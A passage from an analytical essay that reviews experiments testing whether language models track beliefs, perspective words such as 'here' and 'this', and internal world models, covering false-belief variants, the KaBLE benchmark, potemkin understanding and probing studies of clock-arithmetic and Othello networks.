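*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), by Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, describes a way to predict much of what people do without crediting them with beliefs. A person encounters a thing when, roughly, it is within her view. She registers it at a certain place if that is where she last encountered it. The scheme predicts that people will act as if things were where they register them. Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the blue cupboard, so he will go there. Someone can predict this by relating Maxi, the chocolate and the cupboard, without considering the claim that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard or thinking of Maxi as taking that claim to be true.

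Butterfill and Apperly thought infants might use such a scheme, and adults too when they have to be quick. It fails when someone does not realise that what seem to be two things are one. Suppose Lois sees Superman land on the roof and, a minute later, Clark Kent walk into the storeroom. Registration relates her to the man himself, however she thinks of him. She last saw that man going into the storeroom, so the scheme predicts that she will look for Superman there.

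The table below compares the answers four rules give to this question and to four questions about a cat. The first cat question comes from Kosinski, and the others follow Ullman's alterations. In each story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box.

| Where will this person look? | By what the person believes | By where the thing is | By where the person last saw it | By where it was first |
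|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, who knows nothing of the move | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Box | Box | Basket |
| John, after Mark phones to say he will move it | Box | Box | Basket | Basket |
| John, who looks around and can see into a glass box | Box | Box | Box | Basket |
| Lois, looking for Superman | Roof | Storeroom | Storeroom | Roof |

The original question about John distinguishes a child who understands belief from one who goes by the facts alone, but not from one who follows either of the last two rules. GPT-3.5's answers to all four questions about the cat fit the last column. For example, it gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although he had just taken it out. Its success on the original story was therefore very weak evidence that it understood belief.

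Newer models give a different pattern of answers. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. All four got full marks when one character had told another that the object had been moved, so they were not simply naming its original location or the last place the character saw it. But Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored nothing when the character could have seen the object in its new place because it was inside a transparent container or on top of a container. GPT-5 got half marks on the stories with transparent containers and none on the others. In one of these stories, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's summary of its reasoning described this as a "classic false belief task"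 and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story about the transparent container step by step. Their results suggest that models often fail it because they do not infer that a person who sees the container recognises what is in it. A model with this gap could still understand that people act on false beliefs. Lacking the idea of belief would not explain why a model succeeds when the story involves a telephone call but fails when the container is transparent.

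People make such mistakes too. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Some of Ullman's wording may have been confusing. For example, his story about the telephone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Whatever the reason, many adults fail on these stories, so failing on them doesn't show that someone has no concept of belief.

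*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigates how language models solve false-belief tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin and colleagues compared stories about false beliefs with matched problems about other things that can fail to match the world, such as photographs. One group of the network's components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. They conclude that general procedures contribute to success on false-belief tasks, but leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

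This result weakens the case that the model has a special ability to read minds, but it is more encouraging on the question of whether the model refers to facts. Someone who thinks in terms of facts has to distinguish how things are from how a belief, a sentence or an old photograph represents them. A procedure that detects any divergence between the two comes closer to this than a rule about where people last saw an object. But it could also amount to detecting that a story mentions two places for the same object.

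### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a general account of when a test designed for people is informative about a machine. They treat a way of understanding a concept as a function that sorts strings of text into valid and invalid uses, and one such function is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong consistently, so a teacher can detect the mistake with one or two questions. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding of the concept would answer entirely correctly.

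The argument that a good score shows understanding therefore depends on a premise about the test-taker, which Mancoridis and colleagues state as the condition that models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways as people, and in no others. A weaker condition would be enough. A model may be incapable of some human mistakes, as long as it cannot misunderstand the concept and still answer every keystone question correctly. The cat stories show how a machine can violate even this weaker condition. If children go either by belief or by the facts, the single question about John is a keystone for them, but not for a system that might name the first place mentioned.

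A "potemkin" is a wrong answer from a model that has answered the keystone questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models, using definitions as keystones. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then had the models classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new examples and edit existing ones. The models got about 40% of the production tasks and about 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples, which was published as a rate of 55% on a scale where 100% means guessing between two answers. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

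These results support the earlier point that a model's ability to define "fact" is poor evidence that it follows the rules for thinking about facts. But they depend on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. This is plausible for haikus but less so for game theory, where a student can recite the definition of an equilibrium and still fail to find one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The condition on misunderstandings does not depend on those rates and applies to any model.

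### Longer conversations and deliberate actions

A harder test is to ask about the same beliefs in several ways. In the FANToM benchmark, published in late 2023, people join and leave a conversation. The questions are about who believes what, who could answer a certain question and who has heard a piece of information. A strict score gives the model credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about beliefs correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 on this measure in 2023, while graduate students scored 87.5.

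*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports rerunning the benchmark on 174 of its 870 sets of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The models did better at choosing between two descriptions of someone's belief than at listing everyone who knew something. People scored almost the same on every type of question, as expected if they answered them all from a single picture of who knew what.

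Part of the remaining gap may come from faults in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin tells Elena about a family tradition and she leaves. Nina comes in later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina was not there when he described it. One model answered yes, because Collin seems to have taken her for Elena. This answer is at least as good as the official one, and it attributes to Collin a mistake about identity, a kind of mistake that Butterfill and Apperly's minimal scheme cannot handle. A single example does not establish an ability, but new stories about mistaken identity would be more informative than further stories about moved objects.

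Other recent tests give mixed results. *CoMMET* (2026), which takes its tasks from a booklet designed for children, reports almost perfect scores for new models on simple tasks. The models did worse when characters held different beliefs and when the task was to explain why someone had acted in a certain way. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o had a consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, even one unlike ours, and concluded that it did not. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024.

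*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether people and models could plan actions that would lead somebody else to form a particular belief. When the intended belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks, people in about 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 48%. According to Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and took part in the study, both people and models had more difficulty producing false beliefs than true ones. Producing a false belief on purpose requires distinguishing how things are from how they will seem to somebody else. This makes GPT-5's result better evidence than another pass on a story about Maxi, which a model could achieve by naming the first place mentioned. However, a model could also succeed at the planning tasks by learning which actions usually lead to which responses.

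### "I believe that"

In false-belief stories, the reader must infer what somebody believes. KaBLE, a benchmark on knowledge and belief, includes questions that state the belief outright. One has the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is always yes, so giving it requires no knowledge of *p*.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested fifteen models in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and twenty-four in a larger study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025). The benchmark applies thirteen tasks to 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, for a total of 13,000 questions. In some tasks, the model must verify a claim, either stated alone or preceded by the user's "I know that" or "I believe that". In others, it must confirm what the user or a third person, such as James, believes. The rest concern knowledge about knowledge, as in "James knows that Mary knows that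 *p*."

In the 2025 study, recent models were more than 90% accurate in judging whether statements were true. They were much less accurate in confirming that a user held a false belief. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Yet if the false belief belonged to someone like James, recent models confirmed it about 95% of the time. (News reports did not always describe the failure correctly. The summary in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* has the models failing to correct false beliefs, when in fact they failed to acknowledge them, often because they were busy correcting them.)

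The same models accepted that James held false beliefs but denied that the user did. They could therefore separate a belief from the facts, which suggests that something about the exchange with the user led them to answer a different question. Taken alone, their answers to the user look like the case that Glauer and Hildebrandt consider impossible. A system that answers "No, you don't believe that" because the claim is false seems to go by facts alone and ignore the user's perspective, much as Roessler and Perner say three-year-olds do.

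Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They replaced "believe" with seventeen other expressions. On average, the models were 50 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones after "I vaguely remember", and 28 points less accurate after "I believe". After "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. This reversal makes sense if the models were checking whether the claim was true, since it is correct to doubt a falsehood and the models tended to confirm whatever attitude they judged correct.

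The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In a sample of 9,000 responses, about 43% checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, the responses that checked it gave the right answer about the user's belief 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For four expressions of belief, including "I believe" and "I think", average accuracy on false claims was 48%. It rose to 81% when the prompt added a reminder that the task was to answer the question about the user's stated belief and not to check facts, and fell to 37% when the prompt required fact-checking.

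Scores varied widely between models, and newer models did not always do better. With "I believe", the 2026 model Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 33% of false beliefs, while the older Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 93%. With the reminder, their scores rose to 96% and 100%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, so their results do not show whether those models still make the mistake.

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs and were confused about the task. The first claim goes further than the evidence supports. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100%. The researchers moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for a position but not for the word. A model could also answer correctly by matching the question to the statement it repeats, without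 understanding what belief is. A low score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model confuses beliefs with facts, and a high score is even weaker evidence that it understands the difference.

The verification tasks bear more directly on how a system treats facts. Whether *p* is true does not depend on whether the user has written "I know that *p*" or "I believe that *p*", so a system that treats facts as independent of belief should give the same verdict in both cases. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll points out that the models were accurate after phrases that imply truth, such as "I know", and less accurate after others. This might mean that the models don't treat facts as independent of belief, but they might also take "I know" as a sign that the speaker has good evidence, as a reader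 reasonably could. An experimenter could separate these explanations by using claims that the model reliably gets right when they appear alone. If its verdict still changed with the user's choice of verb, the second explanation would be less plausible.

### Failing without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Strachan and colleagues used an experiment to separate the two. In one of their stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill is going to replace them. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, people say no. GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not provide enough information, so it scored below people.

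GPT-4 might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, or it might have worked it out and held back. To find out which, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original test, but the right answer there was always that the speaker did not know, so a model biased towards that answer would score well. When the researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker probably did know, LLaMA2-70B's answers were no different from those for neutral stories, while GPT-4's answers changed as people's did. LLaMA2-70B therefore had a weaker grasp of the stories than GPT-4, despite its higher score on the original test.

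Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a more general effect in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). In several kinds of task, models scored lower when the test method was more demanding, especially if the models were small. For example, researchers can test a model's grasp of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence, or by asking it which sentence is correct. The second method is more demanding because the model must also understand a question about grammar.

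The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a fair comparison has to allow for such demands on both sides. Researchers can place people under a machine's constraints, or a machine under human ones. Strachan and colleagues did something like this when they gave people the altered false-belief stories, which changed what the models' failures meant.

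Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which researchers may be biased against machines. One is to assume that a failure always reveals a lack of competence. The other is to deny competence to a machine that succeeds, merely because its procedure differs from ours. Street and colleagues agree that a machine can be competent while using a different procedure, as long as that procedure is general and robust enough. Block's example of the Martians supports the same conclusion.

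The distinction can also become an excuse, because no result will count against a model if every failure can be attributed to the wording of the question. Anyone who attributes a failure to performance should therefore make a prediction, as in the case of Jill's curtains, where the error disappeared after a change that left the inference just as difficult. The alterations with glass boxes are less settled. Pi and colleagues' explanation predicts that a model will succeed once the story states that John recognises what is in the box. If a model still failed, it would become more likely that it lacks an idea of belief.

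### Mistakes that people also make

Mistakes that models share with people can be better evidence than shared successes. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports one such mistake in tests of forty-one open-weight models. Both people and models are more inclined to attribute a false belief to someone when the text describes what she "thinks".

The bias clearly comes from how people use the word "thinks". Someone who writes "Mira thinks the apple is in the drawer" often means to suggest that it isn't, since otherwise she could have written that Mira knows. A person could learn this from conversation and a network could learn it from text without the two having the same idea of belief. The shared mistake was therefore likely on both hypotheses, so it is weak evidence for either over the other.

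Street and colleagues found that people did worse on statements with four mental states than on those with three or five, and so did GPT-4. Flan-PaLM's scores did not recover after four. The researchers suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at five, and that GPT-4 may have learned the pattern of human performance from its training data. There were only fourteen statements at each level, so the wording of particular statements could also have caused the dip.

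A distinctively human error would be striking in an infant or an animal, because neither has read what people write. A language model, however, has been trained to reproduce human text, including its mistakes. An error that the model shares with people is stronger evidence of a shared way of thinking if the error doesn't appear in what people write, or if a system that only imitated the text would have given a different answer.

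## Tests of language models on "here", "there" and other referring words

Glauer and Hildebrandt hold that using "here" and "there" by their rules is enough to show that something thinks in terms of facts. If they are right, experimenters can test AI systems for this kind of thinking. Several groups have tested models on such words, though for other reasons. The most useful of these tests are those where a plausible guess or a familiar phrase gives the wrong answer.

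### Quotation marks

When a speaker reports what someone else said without quoting them, "here" still refers to the speaker's own location. Suppose Jonas phones from an orchard, and Mira, in her kitchen, tells a friend, "Jonas says that the apples are sweeter here." Strictly, "here" refers to her kitchen. If she quotes him instead (Jonas says, "The apples are sweeter here"), it refers to the orchard.

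Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested whether four models from 2024 follow this rule for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". They used 100 sentences for each word, with and without quotation marks, and put each version after two different stories, for a total of 1,600 multiple-choice questions. One story suggested reading the word from the speaker's point of view, and the other from that of the person whose words she was reporting. For example, "Peter says that I am smart" might follow a story in which Peter is either kind or very arrogant. The story about an arrogant Peter could lead a reader to think he was praising himself, but without quotation marks "I" still means the speaker.

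| Word | Without quotation marks | With quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| I | 99% right on average | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro above 94%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%, DeepSeek-V3 as low as 17% with a misleading story |
| you | Gemini 92%; the story swayed all four models | Lower for all four |
| here | Above 96% with one kind of story, below 2% with the other | From about 37% (GPT-4o) to above 97% (DeepSeek) |
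| tomorrow | High, because the models nearly always chose the speaker's tomorrow | Very low, for the same reason; Claude and Gemini were always wrong |

GPT-4o and Gemini followed the rule for "I" almost regardless of what the story suggested, so plausibility doesn't explain those answers. When "here" appeared outside quotation marks, the answers depended almost entirely on what the story suggested.

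Oğuz and colleagues did not test people, who may also follow the story. Many listeners would take Mira's first sentence to be about the orchard, because Jonas probably meant the orchard. The low scores on "here" therefore show that the models depart from the grammatical rule, but perhaps not from what adults do.

### Which dogs there are

A reader also has to track which things a text has established as existing. "John owns a dog. The dog is cute" is fine, but "John doesn't own a dog. The dog is cute" is odd, because the second sentence has no dog to refer to. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) tested seven models on such pairs by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the same continuation after different openings. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to "The dog is very cute" when one person owned a dog than when nobody did.

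The models had more trouble with "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", after which "the dog" is unclear because there are two. People recognised in about 75% of cases that "the dog" fits better when only John owns one, but Llama 3 70B was the only model to beat chance on this comparison. Changing Mark's "a dog" to "a different dog" improved the models' performance. Zhu and Frank conclude that the models had not taken the two mentions of "a dog" to introduce two dogs. This resembles the difficulty of telling apart two identical toys, except that here the descriptions are identical rather than the looks. But the models also gave "The dogs are very cute" the highest probability after this opening, so they had not missed the second dog entirely.

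Some of the models' successes depended on particular words. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used openings such as "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow." The two negations cancel out, so there is a cow, and the next sentence can call it "it". Three of the six models did not reliably prefer this opening to "The farmer didn't own a cow." When the next sentence began with "in fact", most models did better on this comparison, but all of them preferred "The farmer didn't own a cow" to "The farmer owned a cow" as an opening. "In fact" doesn't affect whether there is a cow, and people's preferences stayed the same. The models also preferred "or" to "and" in "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian", but this preference fell to about chance when "either" was removed.

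Zhu and colleagues take this to show that models rely on particular words, whereas people respond to the structure of a sentence. That is probably right for these models, though they were all small or old. Their measure also depends on how well "in fact" fits the context. The phrase usually introduces a correction or a surprise, so a model might assign it a low probability after a plain statement even if it interprets the mention of the cow correctly. People did not always follow the structure either. After "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", they accepted "He also feeds it" more readily than linguistic theory allows, while the models' results agreed with the theory.

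### "This" and "that" across a table

"This" and "that" depend on the speaker's position, much as "here" and "there" do. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, described two people facing each other, with one item near each of them and another in between. One of them says, for example, "Take this cup", and the question is what is left afterwards. Respondents had to work out which item the speaker meant and remove it. They could choose one or more of four options: the two end items, the middle one, and "all of the above". The researchers put such questions to 160 native speakers of English and 160 of Chinese, who gave 6,400 answers in total.

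English speakers did well when they were the ones speaking. When the other person said "this", only 62.5% interpreted it from that person's side of the table, and 37% interpreted it from their own. Chinese speakers rarely made this mistake (9.5%), but they split almost evenly over which item "that" referred to, regardless of who was speaking.

The five models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered differently from both groups. They often chose "all of the above", which people almost never did. Qwen3 Max gave this answer to 76–84% of the English questions that used only "this" or "that". Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not understand the contrast between near and far.

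The paper's own figures, however, suggest that GPT-5.1 handled the speaker's position better than many adults on this question and did worse at something else. When the other person said "this" in English, GPT-5.1 chose the two items that should remain 60% of the time, about as often as people did. It never chose the two items that would remain if "this" had meant the item on its own side. Most of its other answers were "all of the above", which may mean that it failed to identify which item the speaker meant or failed to remove one.

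Wang and colleagues also criticise the models for answering alike in English and Chinese, when human speakers of the two languages differ. This matters if the aim is to imitate each group of speakers. But if adult speakers of both languages think in terms of facts, the differences between them can't be evidence that they do.

Tests with pictures show a clearer deficit, at least in older models. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) used pictures of a boy and a girl at opposite sides of a table with four identical objects on it. People and seven models had to choose which of four sentences, such as "I prefer this one" and "You prefer that one", one of the children would say. People were right 83% of the time and the best model, GPT-4o, 70.2%. With "mine" and "yours", people scored 93% and the best model 85.7%. Instructing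 the models to reason step by step about the speaker and the object brought their accuracy on "mine" and "yours" close to the human level, but helped little with "this" and "that".

In *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) varied the distance to a single object from 25 centimetres to 2.75 metres. People switch from "this" to "that" as an object gets further away. The four open models they tested did not shift in the same way, though they also failed to name the object's colour and shape correctly in many pictures.

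### Seeing from somewhere else

A model that takes in images has a viewpoint of a sort, the camera's. Experimenters can therefore test whether it answers from that viewpoint when asked about someone else's. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pictures of a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol on the floor, such as a 6, that reads differently when turned around. Adults can say accurately what the person sees, but they take longer the more the person's direction differs from their own.

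The reasoning models did best when the person faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and worse at angles in between. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, named the symbol correctly 45% of the time when the directions nearly matched, 28% and 32% at intermediate angles, and 57% when they were nearly opposite. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the models simply reversed everything, so that 6 became 9 and left became right. This pattern is a signature limit of the kind Butterfill recommends looking for, because a general ability to work out another person's view would not fail at intermediate angles.

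Newer models still have trouble with viewpoints other than the camera's. Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *LeRF* that versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 80–84% of spatial questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint, but only 43–56% from the viewpoint of someone or something in the picture. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to draw arrows on the image showing which way was front, left and up for that person or thing. Its score rose from 47% to 54% from that viewpoint but fell from 80% to 74% from the camera's.

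Models sometimes fail because they don't use an ability they have. In the Director Task, a partition hides one of several blocks from a "director" on the far side of a table. If the director asks for the largest block and the largest is hidden, he must mean the largest one he can see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave twelve such scenes to nine recent models, without letting them write out their reasoning. The models correctly named the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but picked the right block to move only 12% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro picked the right block every time, while seven of the models never did.

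When the models were asked in a single prompt what the director could see and then which block to move, they picked the right block 59.3% of the time. Three of them went from no correct choices to at least ten out of twelve, so their earlier failures were of performance more than competence. People also fail to use what they know about another person's view. In an earlier version of the task, cited by Zhang and colleagues, adults reached for the wrong object 24% of the time and six-year-olds 52%.

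*Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, 2026) tested whether models could interpret a remark from the speaker's position in a house. The models received pictures from a simulated robot's tour of the house and a remark by someone who had seen an object there, such as a book to the left of the bed, while changing a bulb. They had to mark where the object would be. GPT-5.4 missed by an average of 0.315 of the picture's width when it had to infer that the speaker was at the floor lamp, and by 0.311 when the remark mentioned the lamp. Its error fell to 0.189 when it was given a picture taken from the speaker's position. The model also had to work out what "left" meant from that position, and finding the position was evidently not the main difficulty.

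### A substitution test

None of these tests follows one object while the speakers move around, but a simple written test could. In it, a green apple lies on a table. Mira is at the table and Jonas is at the window across the room. Mira says, "The apple here is green." Each question starts from this scene, describes what happens next, and asks whether the next speaker should use "here" or "there" to make the same claim.

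The table compares the correct answers with those of two pattern-matching systems. The first has learned from conversations that a speaker keeps using the same word and the other person uses the opposite one. The second switches words once if the speaker is new, and once more for each movement in the story.

| What happens | Who speaks | Correct word | Each speaker keeps a word | A switch for each change |
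|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Jonas | there | there | there |
| They swap places | Mira | there | here | there |
| They swap places | Jonas | here | there | here |
| Mira walks to the door, then to the stairs | Mira | there | here | here |
| Jonas joins Mira at the table | Mira | here | here | there |
| Jonas joins Mira at the table | Jonas | here | there | here |

A test in which the speakers only swap places would not detect the system that counts changes. That system fails when somebody moves twice without returning to the apple, or when the person who moves is not the one who speaks.

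Someone who guessed would get all six answers right about once in 64 attempts. Someone who followed the rule but got 5% of questions wrong would do so about 74% of the time, so a perfect score favours the rule over guessing by about 47 to 1. But a short program could also get every answer right by listing where everyone and everything is and choosing "here" whenever the speaker and the apple are in the same place. This program follows the rule for choosing between the two words, yet nothing in it corresponds to anyone being right or wrong.

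The test should therefore include a disagreement. Before anyone moves, Jonas says from the window, "The apple there is red." Can he and Mira both be right? They can't, because they are talking about the same apple. A system that went by the wording might say yes, since one sentence is about what is here and the other about what is there. If we add a red apple on the windowsill, and Jonas says "The apple here is red", the two sentences look as if they conflict but are both true. (The instructions in *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), a test for robot-control models, use a related idea. Putting a cube to the left of a bowl and putting it so that the bowl is to its right are the same task.)

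### "Here" for a system with no location

By the usual rule, a text-only model's "here" would refer to the place where it produces its sentences, presumably a data centre. That would make "I am here" true but useless, because the model can't perceive or reach for anything there. If a user asks her phone "Is it raining here?", a sensible answer is about the place where she is, so any "here" in the reply refers to her location.

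A better candidate is the model's position in the conversation. A writer who refers to a list as "the list below" has to call it "the list above" once the text has moved past it. So text has its own rule for substituting one phrase for another, and the rule applies to the model's position as well as to people's.

A conversation also has roles, which "I" and "you" could refer to. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical messages into the model's turn, the user's turn or the system instructions, and compared the network's internal activity. In 13 of 25 open models, the activity distinguished the model's own turn from the other two. Seven of these models could also identify the message as their own, and no model could do so without the internal difference. When the researchers edited this part of the activity, models denied that their own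 messages were theirs or became more likely to identify the user's messages as their own. The model need not have written the messages in its turn, so the internal difference depends on the role rather than the actual author. It may give "I" something to refer to, but it does not give the model a location from which an apple could be near or far.

Glauer and Hildebrandt require a speaker to think of herself as one thing among others in a shared space. Probably not every thought about a fact needs this. A historian reading two soldiers' letters can work out that one soldier's "this hill" is the other's "that hill over there", and that they disagree about who held it. Her own location plays no part in the reasoning. If a model could work out both things from new letters, it would be odd to deny that it understood the letters merely because it had no location.

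A system's success would still be better evidence if the system had a location of its own. A system with a camera has a view that can mislead it, as happened with most of the models in the Director Task. If it answers correctly from the director's side anyway, it has kept his view separate from its own. As with the story about Maxi, a text-only model has no view of its own to set aside, so the same correct answer is weaker evidence. The substitution test would therefore be most informative with a robot in Jonas's place. The robot would have to talk about the apple while moving around the room and, when the lighting had misled it, say that the apple over there had been green all along.

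## Whether correct outputs come from a model of the situation

A system that always uses "here" and "there" correctly may keep track of where everyone is standing, or it may have learned a pattern among the words. With artificial networks, researchers can go beyond the answers by recording the activity of every unit, altering it, and seeing how the output changes. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks that add numbers, play board games or give directions, because they know exactly what there is to represent.

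### One sum, two methods

Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on sums like this for a 59-hour clock. The networks usually learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, but they computed the answer from those points in different ways.

On a twelve-hour clock, ten is 300° clockwise from the top and three is at 90°. A network that uses what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock method adds these angles to get 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is one o'clock. A network that uses the Pizza method works with the point midway between ten and three. This point is just above the centre of the face, in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives one o'clock. Five and eight add up to one as well. Their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre,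 in the direction of 195°, and doubling that angle gives 390°, again one o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the face like the cuts in a pizza.

Both kinds of network give every possible answer *c* a score and choose the highest. If *w* is the angle of one hour, here 30°, the scores for *a* + *b* are:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

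Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is about 0.26 for 10 + 3 and about 0.97 for 7 + 6. The Clock gives the correct answer, one o'clock, a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.26 and 0.97. The factor shrinks the scores of all twelve answers equally, so one o'clock still wins. The Pizza fails only if the two numbers are exactly opposite each other, like one and seven, because the midpoint is then the centre and every score is zero. (That can't happen with 59 hours. Nearly opposite numbers still cause trouble, which the networks reduced by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders.)

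A network's scores could therefore show which method it used, but its final answers could not. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Because scores are also outputs, whether two systems behave alike depends partly on how much detail of their outputs is recorded.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two methods also depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one procedure, which combines several partial clues about the answer. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle supplies a rougher clue of this kind, and a few circles together single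 out the answer. On this description, the Clock and the Pizza differ about as much as two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. They don't seem to differ in ontology either, since both treat numbers as points on circles. Like Block's Martians, they show that systems can use different methods and still divide up the subject matter in the same way.

A single network can move from memorising answers to calculating them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock of 113 hours. The network soon got all its training sums right and most other sums wrong, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. By disabling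 parts of the network at different stages, the researchers found that a general method had formed gradually before the jump, and that a penalty on large weights then cleared away the memorised answers. The network's answers to new sums showed when a calculation had replaced this small version of Block's lookup table, but its answers to the training sums did not, because they were correct almost throughout.

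### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million lists of random but legal moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, and was never given the board or the rules.

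After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal about 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any game that began on C5, a quarter of the game tree, still ranked an illegal move first only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a certain square is empty, black or white. The simplest probes, which only add up weighted activity, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer did much better, and the best misclassified only 1.7%. Such a probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves instead of reading it from the network, so the researchers also tried it on a network with random weights, where it misclassified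 at least a quarter of the squares.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, although the tree makes no use of their number. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relied on this internal board, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board. On average they contained 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions would have contained 2.68. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), so the network cannot have copied these responses from its training games.

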